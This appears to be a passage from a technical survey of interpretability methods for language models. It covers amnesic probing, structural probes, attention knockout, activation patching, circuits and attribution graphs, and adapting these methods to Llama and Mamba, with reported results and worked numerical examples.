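Even a perfectly selective probe can find information in the hidden states that the network never uses. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that tests whether the network uses the information by removing it and measuring how much the network's performance drops.

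To remove a property such as part of speech, the researchers first train an ordinary linear probe to predict it. They then remove the directions in the hidden states that the probe relies on, so the probe can no longer use them. They train a new probe on the altered hidden states, remove its directions too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Finally, they pass the altered hidden states through the rest of the network and check how often it still predicts the right word.

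Removing many directions from a hidden state would hurt any network's performance, so Elazar and colleagues also remove the same number of random directions. If that hurts performance as much, the experiment provides no evidence that the network used the property. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words after directions are removed from its last layer. In the "visible" rows the word was in the input, and in the "masked" rows BERT had to infer it from context, as in its training.

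| Property removed | Word | Intact | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Visible | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Part of speech | Masked | 57.0% | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Start of a phrase | Visible | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Start of a phrase | Masked | 57.7% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Dependency relation | Visible | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Dependency relation | Masked | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

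BERT clearly uses part of speech. Phrase starts are the best example of information that is present but unused in the last layer. A probe could identify them in visible text with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet removing this information from that layer did no harm. When Elazar and colleagues removed it from earlier layers in the masked condition, the effect was small and was largest at layers 5 and 7.

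The test hardly works for dependency relations. Removing the 41 kinds of relation from the visible words took out 738 of the 768 dimensions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information is important for predicting words, but a gap of five points between two networks that barely worked is weak support, and with masked words there was no gap at all. When they gave the network the correct labels back and retrained its final step, accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but not for dependency relations, so the procedure had removed more than the relations themselves.

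Amnesic probing also suggests that a network may not use information in the layer where a probe extracts it best. When the input words were unmasked, probes could identify parts of speech with over 80% accuracy in every layer of BERT-base, but removing part-of-speech information did the most damage in layer 11 of 12. Tenney and colleagues had located this information in the early layers. The studies used different sizes of BERT, but they also measured different things, since information can be easy to extract many layers before it has its main effect.

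The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and it may also remove information correlated with the property. Two newer techniques, mean projection and LEACE, do less damage to other information. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), removing random directions hurt the network more than the original procedure did in two of three cases, which makes those results impossible to interpret. This never happened with the newer techniques. The paper recommends starting with mean projection because it requires less computation.

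### Probes on current language models

Most of these results come from ELMo and BERT. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) applied structural and polar probes to Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large, and found that the probes tend to link words that are close together. In simple sentences with adverbs between the subject and the verb, two intervening words were enough to lower accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes often linked the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet", and so got the parse wrong.

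This is almost the running example, and the result is less hopeful than the one in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the original method. In that post, a probe on BERT-large kept the subject and verb close together in four sentences with a growing number of attractors, although the trees contained other errors. Four sentences are weak evidence, but part of the difference may be real, because Diego-Simón and colleagues found the problem somewhat milder in BERT, which combines information from words on both sides.

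The probe also had more trouble when a second noun matched the subject in number, since either noun could then go with the verb, whereas a model choosing a verb has more trouble with an attractor that differs in number from the subject. Diego-Simón and colleagues suspect that the probe's training sentences partly caused its errors, because most of their links join neighbouring words. The probes still did far better than distances between the unprocessed hidden states.

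*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with more accurate probe parses also make fewer grammatical mistakes, as they should if probes measure grammatical ability. The study covered 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters and used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model should give the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one. The structural probe's accuracy explained about 5% of the differences in BLiMP performance between models overall and less than 1% for subject-verb agreement, and neither relationship was statistically significant. The study also checked whether the probe found the decisive link in difficult sentences, such as the one from subject to verb. The probe and the model both succeeded or both failed in only 40% to 60% of cases.

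Only one phenomenon, the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to, showed a significant correlation. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because a control probe, trained to predict similarity of meaning rather than grammar, could also correlate strongly with a single grammatical test. Their study is strong evidence against using probe scores to rank models by how well they handle grammar, but it doesn't show that models fail to use grammatical structure when predicting a verb. A probe that misses distant subjects would produce the same mismatch even if the models always used the links between those subjects and their verbs.

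Chen and Chin (2026) report a more favourable result in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*. They trained structural probes on 13 Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, then tested the probes on questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?". The pronoun and the verb "eat" are one link apart in all three, so a probe that had only learned its training task should give the same distance for each. In most layers of every model, the distance was shorter in the "think" questions than in the "see" questions, and longer in the "expect" questions.

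Chen and Chin explain the pattern by a theory in which a complete clause binds its parts more tightly. The probes' training labels contain no such distinction, so it must come from the hidden states, whether or not the theory is right. The effects are modest, at roughly 5% to 20% of the usual distance. Because the sentences also differ in wording, the researchers ran a second test that kept the sentence but replaced the main verb's activation with the one from another question. This shifted two measured distances in opposite directions, as the theory predicts, but only in 8 of the 13 models. They leave open whether any of this affects what the models write.

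The main finding of 2019 still holds for current models. Their hidden states contain much more of a sentence's grammatical structure than word order or the words themselves would provide. It is much riskier to conclude that a probe's parse of one sentence is the network's own analysis, especially when another noun comes between the subject and the verb.

### Choosing a probe, a layer, a baseline and a control

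A linear probe is the best starting point for testing whether the last position of "the key to the cabinets" contains the subject's number in a GPT-type model. If it fails, a probe with a small hidden layer of perhaps ten units can detect information in a less accessible form. A hidden layer of 1,000 units would probably score higher, but the result would be harder to interpret. For a structural probe, 64 dimensions are usually enough, and Chen and Chin used the same number for all 13 models.

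Reporting every layer is better than reporting only the best one. In Chen and Chin's study, two effects measured on the same pair of words never peaked in the same layer of any model, so picking the peak would have given a different "grammar layer" for each effect. Agarwal and colleagues found that parses were usually most accurate in the first half of the network. That half is a reasonable place to look first, but parse accuracy doesn't measure where the information has its effect.

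The baselines should include the word embeddings alone and a copy of the network with random weights. In this example, another baseline should guess that the subject has the same grammatical number as the last noun. That guess is often right in ordinary text, so the test set needs plenty of fragments like "the key to the cabinets", where it is wrong.

A control should test for the shortcut that a probe is most likely to use. Hewitt and Liang's random labels detect memorised words, but a probe can rely on other patterns. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Success was more common for earlier positions, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore gave every position a fixed random label, and a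 second shuffled the real labels among hidden states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

For the agreement example, the analyst could shuffle the singular and plural labels among fragments that end in the same noun, then train a second probe on the shuffled labels. If the original probe is more accurate, it has found information about "key" in the hidden state above "cabinets". To test whether the model uses this information to choose "is", the analyst can remove the probe's direction and, separately, a random direction, then compare how much each removal reduces the gap between the logits for "is" and "are".

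## Testing a relation by changing the network as it runs

Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses a piece of information, but not how that information moved from one word to another. To test a route, an analyst can block it while the network runs, or send different information along it, and measure the change in the output. These experiments give the most direct evidence that the position of "cabinets" gets the subject's number from "key", although they have their own sources of error.

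### Blocking attention

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, call their version attention knockout. It works like the mask in GPT-type models, but on links that the analyst chooses. For the running example, the procedure is:

1. Run "the key to the cabinets" normally and record the gap between the logits of "is" and "are".
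2. Choose a few neighbouring layers. In every head of those layers, set the score from "cabinets" to "key" to minus infinity.
3. Run the fragment again and record the new gap.
4. Move the window of layers up and repeat.

A window works better than a single layer because a head in the next layer might fetch the same information.

Blocking one link also changes the other weights, since the softmax still makes them sum to 1. In the earlier softmax example, a head at "cabinets" gave the five tokens weights of 0.07, 0.50, 0.18, 0.07 and 0.18. With "key" blocked, the weights become 0.13, 0, 0.37, 0.13 and 0.37, so the head takes in twice as much from "to". Value zeroing avoids this side effect because it doesn't change the weights.

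Geva and colleagues studied statements such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". They blocked attention between chosen positions across windows of nine layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J. Stopping the last position from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Stopping it from attending to the other words cut the probability by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to pick up the relation ("is owned by") first and the subject later. Further experiments suggested that early feed-forward parts add facts about the subject at its last token, and attention heads later extract the answer from there. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found, however, that in Qwen-based models early attention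 layers contribute more at the subject's last token than the feed-forward parts do.

A small effect is hard to interpret because the block closes only the direct link. In pythia-1b, some of the signal about the subject's number travels through the preposition, and the block leaves that route open. A block in layer ten also can't remove information that "cabinets" received in layer five.

Blocking any link disturbs the network, so a large effect needs a control. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks links in windows of four layers and, for comparison, blocks other kinds of links in the same layers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) blocks every position except the first and the current one. The first token is the usual attention sink, so leaving it open helps the model keep working fairly normally.

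### Activation patching

Blocking cuts off everything that "key" might send, including its meaning and its position. Activation patching is more selective. The analyst runs two sentences that differ in one respect and copies an activation from one run into the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run "the keys to the cabinets", the source, and save its activations.
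2. Run "the key to the cabinets", the destination, and record the logit gap.
3. Run the destination again, but overwrite one hidden state or head output with the saved one. Let the rest of the network compute as usual, and record the new gap.

If $g$ is the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are", the recovered fraction is

$$\frac{g_{\text{patched}}-g_{\text{destination}}}{g_{\text{source}}-g_{\text{destination}}}$$

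It is 0 if the copied activation changes nothing and 1 if the answer moves all the way to that of the source. Suppose the gap is 3.0 for "key" and −2.0 for "keys". The results might look like this, with all numbers invented:

| Activation copied from the "keys" run | Gap after patching | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject, layer 2 | −1.9 | 0.98 |
| Hidden state at "cabinets", layer 2 | 2.9 | 0.02 |
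| Hidden state at "to", layer 8 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Output of one head at "cabinets", layer 13 | −0.5 | 0.70 |
| Hidden state at "cabinets", layer 14 | −1.8 | 0.96 |

In this invented network, information about the subject's number is at the subject's position in the early layers and at the last position in the late layers, and one head moves most of it. The fractions don't add up to 1 because they overlap. For instance, the hidden state in the last row already contains the output of the head in the row above.

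Real models behave similarly. In Gemma 2B, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that patching the subject noun's position in early layers switched the verb to match. Yao and colleagues tested whether a single head's output is enough to change the verb in pythia-1b. They swapped the output of one head in layer 13 (counting from zero) at the last position, and the average gap went from 3.48 to −1.25. A complete switch would have given −3.48, so the recovered fraction was 68%. They also tested how much the model depends on that head by replacing its output with its average over many sentences, which removed 67% of the gap.

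They then narrowed the mechanism down to this head and 18 neurons, ten of them at the subject's position. Swapping these together recovered 83%, compared with 88% for a set that included about 6,000 times as many neurons. The small set worked about as well on sentences from Wikipedia, but failed when an adverb followed the phrase. The researchers chose it partly by hand and don't regard it as the complete mechanism. Early in training, two heads in the last layer mostly performed this function. The head in layer 13 later replaced them, with little change in the model's accuracy.

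Researchers can also use patching to compare languages. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) patches every head in turn and measures how similar the resulting maps are across languages.

Copying activations in only one direction can also miss part of a mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare copying from a sentence that produces the behaviour into one that doesn't, which can restore the behaviour, with copying the other way, which can spoil it. Suppose two heads both deliver the subject's number and either is enough. Spoiling one head in a working run doesn't change the answer, so both look unimportant, but restoring either one in a failing run brings the answer back. If the network needs both heads, spoiling either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

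### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), an influential early study, traced a whole behaviour in GPT-2 small in this way. It used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right ending is the name that appears only once, "Mary". The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

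To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. Ordinary patching lets a changed activation affect everything that comes later. In path patching, the change reaches only chosen components, and the other attention heads keep their original outputs. This distinguishes a head that raises the logit of "Mary" directly from one that works through another head. They started at the logits and worked back, taking the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, and found 26 heads in seven groups.

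| Group | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and pass on the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | Last word | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
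| Name movers | Last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | Last word | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Last word | Take over if the name movers stop working |

These heads mostly pass along a position rather than a name. When the researchers altered only the position information in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The second "John" therefore matters because it changes where the name movers attend, which methods that hold attention weights fixed would miss.

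The study tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with an average. The remaining heads still produced 87% of the model's logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, so a close match does not show that a circuit is complete. A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, which should then change in the same way. They did for most sets of heads, but a search for the worst case found a set whose removal left their logit differences 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the original logit difference. The circuit evidently lacked components that the full model could use. The study also left the feed-forward layers running without explaining them.

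The researchers used the circuit to work out how to confuse the model. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

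### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues needed a lot of manual work for one task, and a single head or neuron often has several unrelated roles. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, builds its explanations from smaller units called features. A feature might respond to the word "digital" or promote words that start with D.

The features come from a second network that the researchers train to reproduce the outputs of the original model's feed-forward parts while keeping few features active at a time. Each feature reads the hidden state in one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. Replacing the feed-forward parts with these features gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original in 50% of tests. The tests excluded tokens that the original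 predicted wrongly or with high confidence.

To explain one prediction, the researchers improve the match by fixing the attention weights and normalisation at their values in the original run. They also add error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. The outputs then match exactly, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, words and error nodes. These contributions are the links of an attribution graph. The full graph can have millions of links, so the researchers prune it, keeping those that most influence the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

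In one example, the 18-layer model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their initials, and from there to features that promote "DAG". The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by reversing features in the original model. Reversing the features for any of the three words weakened the features for its initial, as the graph predicted. "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, but neither the graph nor the test could show this, because both held the attention weights fixed.

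Across many prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph agreed fairly well with the effect of removing the first from the original model (rank correlation 0.72). But when the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later and then diverged more with every layer. Error nodes can also hide the whole explanation. In a request for malware written with scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. And because the graphs include only active features, they can miss a feature whose suppression mattered.

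Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, have since replicated and extended this work.

### Why a head attends where it does

Some attribution graphs are nearly useless because they treat attention patterns as fixed. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph links the first "Sally" directly to the output, without showing why the model attended to that word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added this explanation to the graph in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

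If the hidden states behind a query and a key are sums of features, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,\big(u_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,v_j\big)+\text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the strength and direction of a feature at the attending position, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are the strength and direction of a feature at the position it attends to, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. In the earlier example where "to" marks "cabinets" as part of a phrase about the key, the sum would contain a large term that pairs this mark with a feature at "key". The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each link in the graph, so the analyst knows which heads to examine.

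For "Aunt Sally", the important heads combined a general tendency to attend to names with a specific match between features for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only where it affected those heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. Another group of heads had attached this feature to "Sally" by linking a first name to the title before it.

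When the same model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and others did so when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had guessed that the model would work out the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

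The method explains a score but not the final weight, which also depends on the scores of all other positions. In a multiple-choice question, the researchers found that heads attended to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes prevented them from finding out how the model computed that feature. They also had to use a different kind of feature, trained on the hidden states themselves, which makes the links through the feed-forward parts depend more on the particular sentence.

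In a 2026 follow-up, the OpenMOSS group created interpretable units for attention, which appear in the graph alongside the features that replace the feed-forward parts. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, can draw such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

### Choosing the contrast

A patching experiment finds only components that respond to the difference between its two sentences. Changing "key" to "keys" reveals the components that carry the subject's number, but it may miss those that identify the subject, because the subject is in the same place in both sentences. Changing "to" to "and" also makes "are" the correct verb, but it does so by changing the structure of the phrase, not the nouns. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian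 version shows where it handles the language.

Some researchers create the contrast by adding random noise to a word's embedding, so they don't have to write a second sentence. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word replacement on factual statements in GPT-2 XL. The peak effect of the middle feed-forward parts was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement. On the indirect-object task, noise made a helpful head look harmful, and the two methods picked out different sets of heads. When the researchers patched single heads and measured the logit difference, each method found only one of the three name movers. Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement because noise can give the network inputs unlike any it normally receives.

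### Unnatural activations

Even when both sentences are ordinary, patching can create a combination of activations that the network would never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons lie within a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Copying the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

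An unnatural activation is harmless if later layers ignore what makes it unnatural. But it may switch on a pathway that ordinary text never uses, and the experiment can then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026) studied this danger in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting such pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on the test sentences, which included "The keys near the cabinet", and they could switch the pathways off to see which interventions had depended on them.

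The greatest risk came from distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in the hidden states so that swapping activations along it changes the answer. On a task about "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of the method's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways, except when those pathways kept every neuron within its normal range. On verb agreement, the share ranged from almost none to 76%. Yao and colleagues used the same kind of search to find a single direction in their main head that carried nearly all of the head's effect, so that result needs more caution than the one from swapping the head's whole output.

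In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found no sign of this problem when they copied whole hidden states, and signs in at most 0.8% of successes with other standard methods. But when the search had to avoid the most obvious directions, about 30% of its successes on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. However, their check detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of neuron values was abnormal, compared with 80% to 94% of those in which single neurons left their normal range.

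### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. The backup heads had started copying "Mary" instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such compensation made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a head that adds 2 to the logit difference between "is" and "are" would reduce it by only 0.6.

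A small effect from changing one head is therefore weak evidence that the head has no role. One remedy is to change several heads together. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of its heads. Another remedy is to fix the attention of the other heads so that they don't react to the change. When the researchers did this, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads. Fixing attention gives a better measure of what the altered heads normally contribute, while leaving the network free to react shows how much its answer depends on them.

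### Cost

Patching needs a separate run for each component. For one pair of sentences, testing each head of pythia-1b at the last position takes 128 runs, and testing each neuron there takes about 131,000. Because heads can replace or depend on each other, a complete account would require testing every combination of the 128 heads, which is $2^{128}$, or about 3 × 10³⁸, combinations.

Researchers therefore choose what to patch with methods that need less compute. Yao and colleagues shortlisted neurons with a method related to relevance propagation, which scores all the neurons in one backward pass, and then confirmed the choice by patching them.

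In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn a ranking of components instead. At each training step, their method keeps a random number of the highest-ranked components, largely replaces the others with their values from the contrast sentence, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer. The method leads the public Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score measures how much of the logit difference survives when only the top-ranked components keep their original values. Arora and colleagues point out that the score has no upper limit and mostly reflects large sets of components, so a method can score high without finding a small circuit.

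## How the network's design limits the choice of method

Most of the methods described so far come from work on BERT, GPT-2 and models built like them. Newer models keep the same overall structure but change many of the parts, and some replace attention in most of their layers. A method applied to such a model may fail to run, or it may run and return wrong numbers, which is harder to notice.

### Adapting ALTI-Logit

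ALTI-Logit depends closely on the model's design. The software first runs the text through the model and saves the inputs and outputs of the hidden layers. A second, specially written pass then uses the attention weights and the model's own matrices to divide the logit among the words. Arras and colleagues point out that this pass existed only for models that read from left to right and normalise the hidden state before each attention and feed-forward part. ALTI-Logit's developers had used it on GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM.

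Arras and colleagues extended it to Llama models, which required two changes. Llama uses a simpler normalisation, RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its numbers and multiplies it by a learned scale $w$:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(x^2)+\epsilon}}\odot w$$

RMSNorm doesn't subtract a mean or add a shift. If the method fixes the root mean square at its value from the original run, it can divide each word's contribution by that value separately.

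Llama models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values but each head has its own queries. The matrix $W_{OV}$, which turns a hidden state into a head's contribution, therefore combines the group's value matrix with the head's own output matrix. Code written for one value matrix per head will stop with an error or pair heads with the wrong values. If an analyst sets the shared value vector of the word "key" to zero, this removes the word's contribution to every head in the group, so testing one head requires a separate copy of the vector for that head.

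The adapted method still has a weakness. In sample sentences on a small Llama 3 model, it gave a high score to the subject but also to the special token that opens the text.

Arras and colleagues left BERT aside because it would have needed a substantial redesign. One obstacle is where the normalisation sits. If $F$ is an attention or feed-forward part, the two designs are

$$\text{GPT-2: } x^{\text{new}}=x+F(\text{LN}(x)) \qquad \text{BERT: } x^{\text{new}}=\text{LN}(x+F(x))$$

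GPT-2 adds up the outputs of its parts and rescales the sum only at the final normalisation, so each head's output is still a separate term when the model computes the logit. BERT normalises after every addition, twice per layer. In the 12-layer version, a vector added by the first layer's heads passes through 24 normalisations, and a method that traces it to the output would have to account for all of them.

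The other obstacle is reading direction. BERT uses the words on both sides of the blank, while a GPT-type model uses only the words before it. In "the key to the cabinets [blank] a gift", the word "a" also makes "is" more likely, so an explanation that attributes the prediction to "a" could be right for BERT but not for a GPT-type model.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is easier to adapt to a new architecture because it needs a rule for each operation rather than a new calculation for the whole network. Arras and colleagues applied it to BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3, although the best version of LRP differed between model families.

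### Getting the attention weights

Even when a model has attention weights, the software may not return them. Each head produces a weight for every pair of positions, so for a text of 100,000 tokens, one head's table has ten billion entries and takes up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention, computes the weights in small blocks and reuses the same memory for each block, so it never stores the full table.

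For a fragment as short as "the key to the cabinets", the analyst can switch to slower code that keeps the table of attention weights. For a long text, it takes less memory to save the queries and keys and recompute only the rows of interest. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the row for the last position has 100,000 entries per head, which is easy to store. DeltaTrace needs more than one row, so Liang and colleagues rebuild the weights block by block during the backward pass. Their method's extra memory grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the arithmetic still grows with the square of the length.

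Attention weights may also mean something different in a newer model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how Qwen3.5, a family of open models, multiplies each attention head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. This kind of gate makes sinks unnecessary, and in its figures the first token's share of attention falls from 46.7% to 4.8%. Maps from such a model contain fewer misleading lines to the first token, but the analyst also has to read the gate, because a weight of 0.5 on "key" adds almost nothing if the gate is 0.02.

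### Position and gated feed-forward parts

Position codes complicate only some methods. Models that rotate queries and keys to encode position do not rotate the value vectors, so a method that measures only the information in the value vectors does not need to account for the rotation. A method that explains why "cabinets" attended to "key" must account for it, because the matching score for the same two hidden states changes with the distance between the words.

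Gated feed-forward parts, which Llama and many other current models use, affect every method that divides a neuron's output among words. In the older design, a neuron applies a function to one sum. In the gated design, it multiplies two sums, one of which has first passed through a function called Swish or SiLU:

$$h=\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x$$

Suppose the second factor is 2, with 3 coming from "key" and −1 from "to". The gate is 1.5 and depends only on "to", so the neuron's output is 3. If the method treats the gate as a constant, "key" gets 4.5 and "to" gets −1.5. If it splits the output equally between the two factors, "key" gets 2.25 and "to" gets 0.75. Both pairs of scores add up to 3, but "to" lowers the output under the first rule and raises it under the second. DecompX's straight line assumes a neuron with a single sum, so it doesn't determine which rule to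 use. Anyone who reports signed scores for such a model should therefore say which rule produced them.

### Hidden attention in Mamba

Mamba, a state space model, has no attention weights at all. It carries a memory from one token to the next, separately in each of its channels. In the simplest case, where the memory of a channel is a single number $h_t$, the rule is

$$h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t,\qquad y_t=C_th_t$$

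Here $x_t$ is the channel's input at token $t$ and $y_t$ is its output. $A_t$ sets how much of the old memory remains, $B_t$ sets how much of the new input enters it, and $C_t$ sets how strongly the memory affects the output. The network recomputes all three at every token.

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that this rule contains a table much like an attention map. To find it, one substitutes each step into the next. After three tokens, the output is

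$$y_3=C_3A_3A_2B_1\,x_1+C_3A_3B_2\,x_2+C_3B_3\,x_3$$

The number in front of each input acts as the weight from the third token to that input. For example, let the tokens be "key", "to" and "cabinets", with inputs of 2, 1 and −1. Let $A_2=0.9$ and $A_3=0.8$, let the three values of $B$ be 1, 0.2 and 0.5, and let $C_3=1$. Step by step, the memory is 2, then 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.0, then 0.8 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.1. The unrolled formula gives weights of 0.72, 0.16 and 0.50, and the same output:

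$$0.72\times2+0.16\times1+0.50\times(-1)=1.1$$

These weights add up to 1.38, because no softmax forces them to sum to 1, and in a real model they can be negative. The weight on "key" also contains $A_2$, which the network computes at "to". If $A_2$ were 0.1 instead of 0.9, the weight on "key" would fall from 0.72 to 0.08. A word in the middle can therefore erase an earlier word for every later position, which it cannot do in ordinary attention.

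To use rollout on Mamba, Ali and colleagues average the hidden maps over all channels and then follow the usual steps. Averaging is riskier here than in a transformer because the weights can be negative. If one channel gives "key" a weight of 0.7 and another gives it −0.7, the average is zero, although both channels carry information about "key".

The averaging is hard to avoid because there are so many maps. A transformer layer has one per head, while a Mamba layer has at least one per channel. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) gives the example of a Mamba model with 370 million parameters, 48 layers and 1,024 channels. One map per channel makes 49,152 maps for a single sentence, compared with 128 in the transformer pythia-1b. The true number is higher, because the layers use twice as many channels internally and each channel's memory holds several numbers, each with its own map.

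### One formula for Mamba, Griffin and RWKV

A Mamba layer blends each token with the three before it through a short convolution, then applies a SiLU function. Next it applies the memory rule and multiplies the result by a gate. A map of the memory alone leaves out the other steps. If the gate at "cabinets" were 0.1, it would reduce the effective weight on "key" from 0.72 to 0.072.

Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, include all of them by writing each part as a matrix and multiplying:

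$$H=W\,\hat{\alpha}\,Z\,M$$

In the product $H = W\hat\alpha ZM$, $M$ is the convolution, $Z$ the SiLU, $\hat\alpha$ the hidden attention and $W$ the gate. SiLU fits this form because it multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1, which the method fixes at its value from the original run. For that run, multiplying the inputs by $H$ gives what the layer passes to its final linear step. In the researchers' tests on text and images, explanations based on $H$ were better than those based on the hidden attention alone.

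The same approach works for Griffin and RWKV, which also carry a memory forward. Griffin multiplies the old memory by $a_t$ and the new input by $\sqrt{1-a_t^2}$, so it takes in less when it keeps more. RWKV takes a weighted average in which a token's weight decays at a fixed rate as it gets older, and the current token gets a separate bonus. These weights sum to 1 before the gate is applied, which makes them easier to compare with a transformer's. The formula for RWKV omits the step that blends each token's value with the previous token's.

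*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains why the links in such a map are hard to block with a method like attention knockout. The convolution has already copied information from "key" into the next three positions, so the information can still flow from those positions after the link from "key" is cut. In tasks that involved copying or recalling facts, Mamba-2.8b could often still access the supposedly blocked token. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) nevertheless develops a version of knockout for both generations of Mamba. An analyst who uses knockout on Mamba should check that the information is really gone, for example with a probe.

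### From channel maps to token scores

LATIM replaces the thousands of channel maps with one score for each pair of tokens in each layer. It first computes the vector that token $j$ adds to the output at token $i$ across all channels, including the convolution and gate. It then reduces that vector to a number using its length, ALTI's measure of its closeness to the total, or its effect on a logit, as in ALTI-Logit. For the 370-million-parameter model, the first two measures produce 48 maps, and the third combines the layers into one map.

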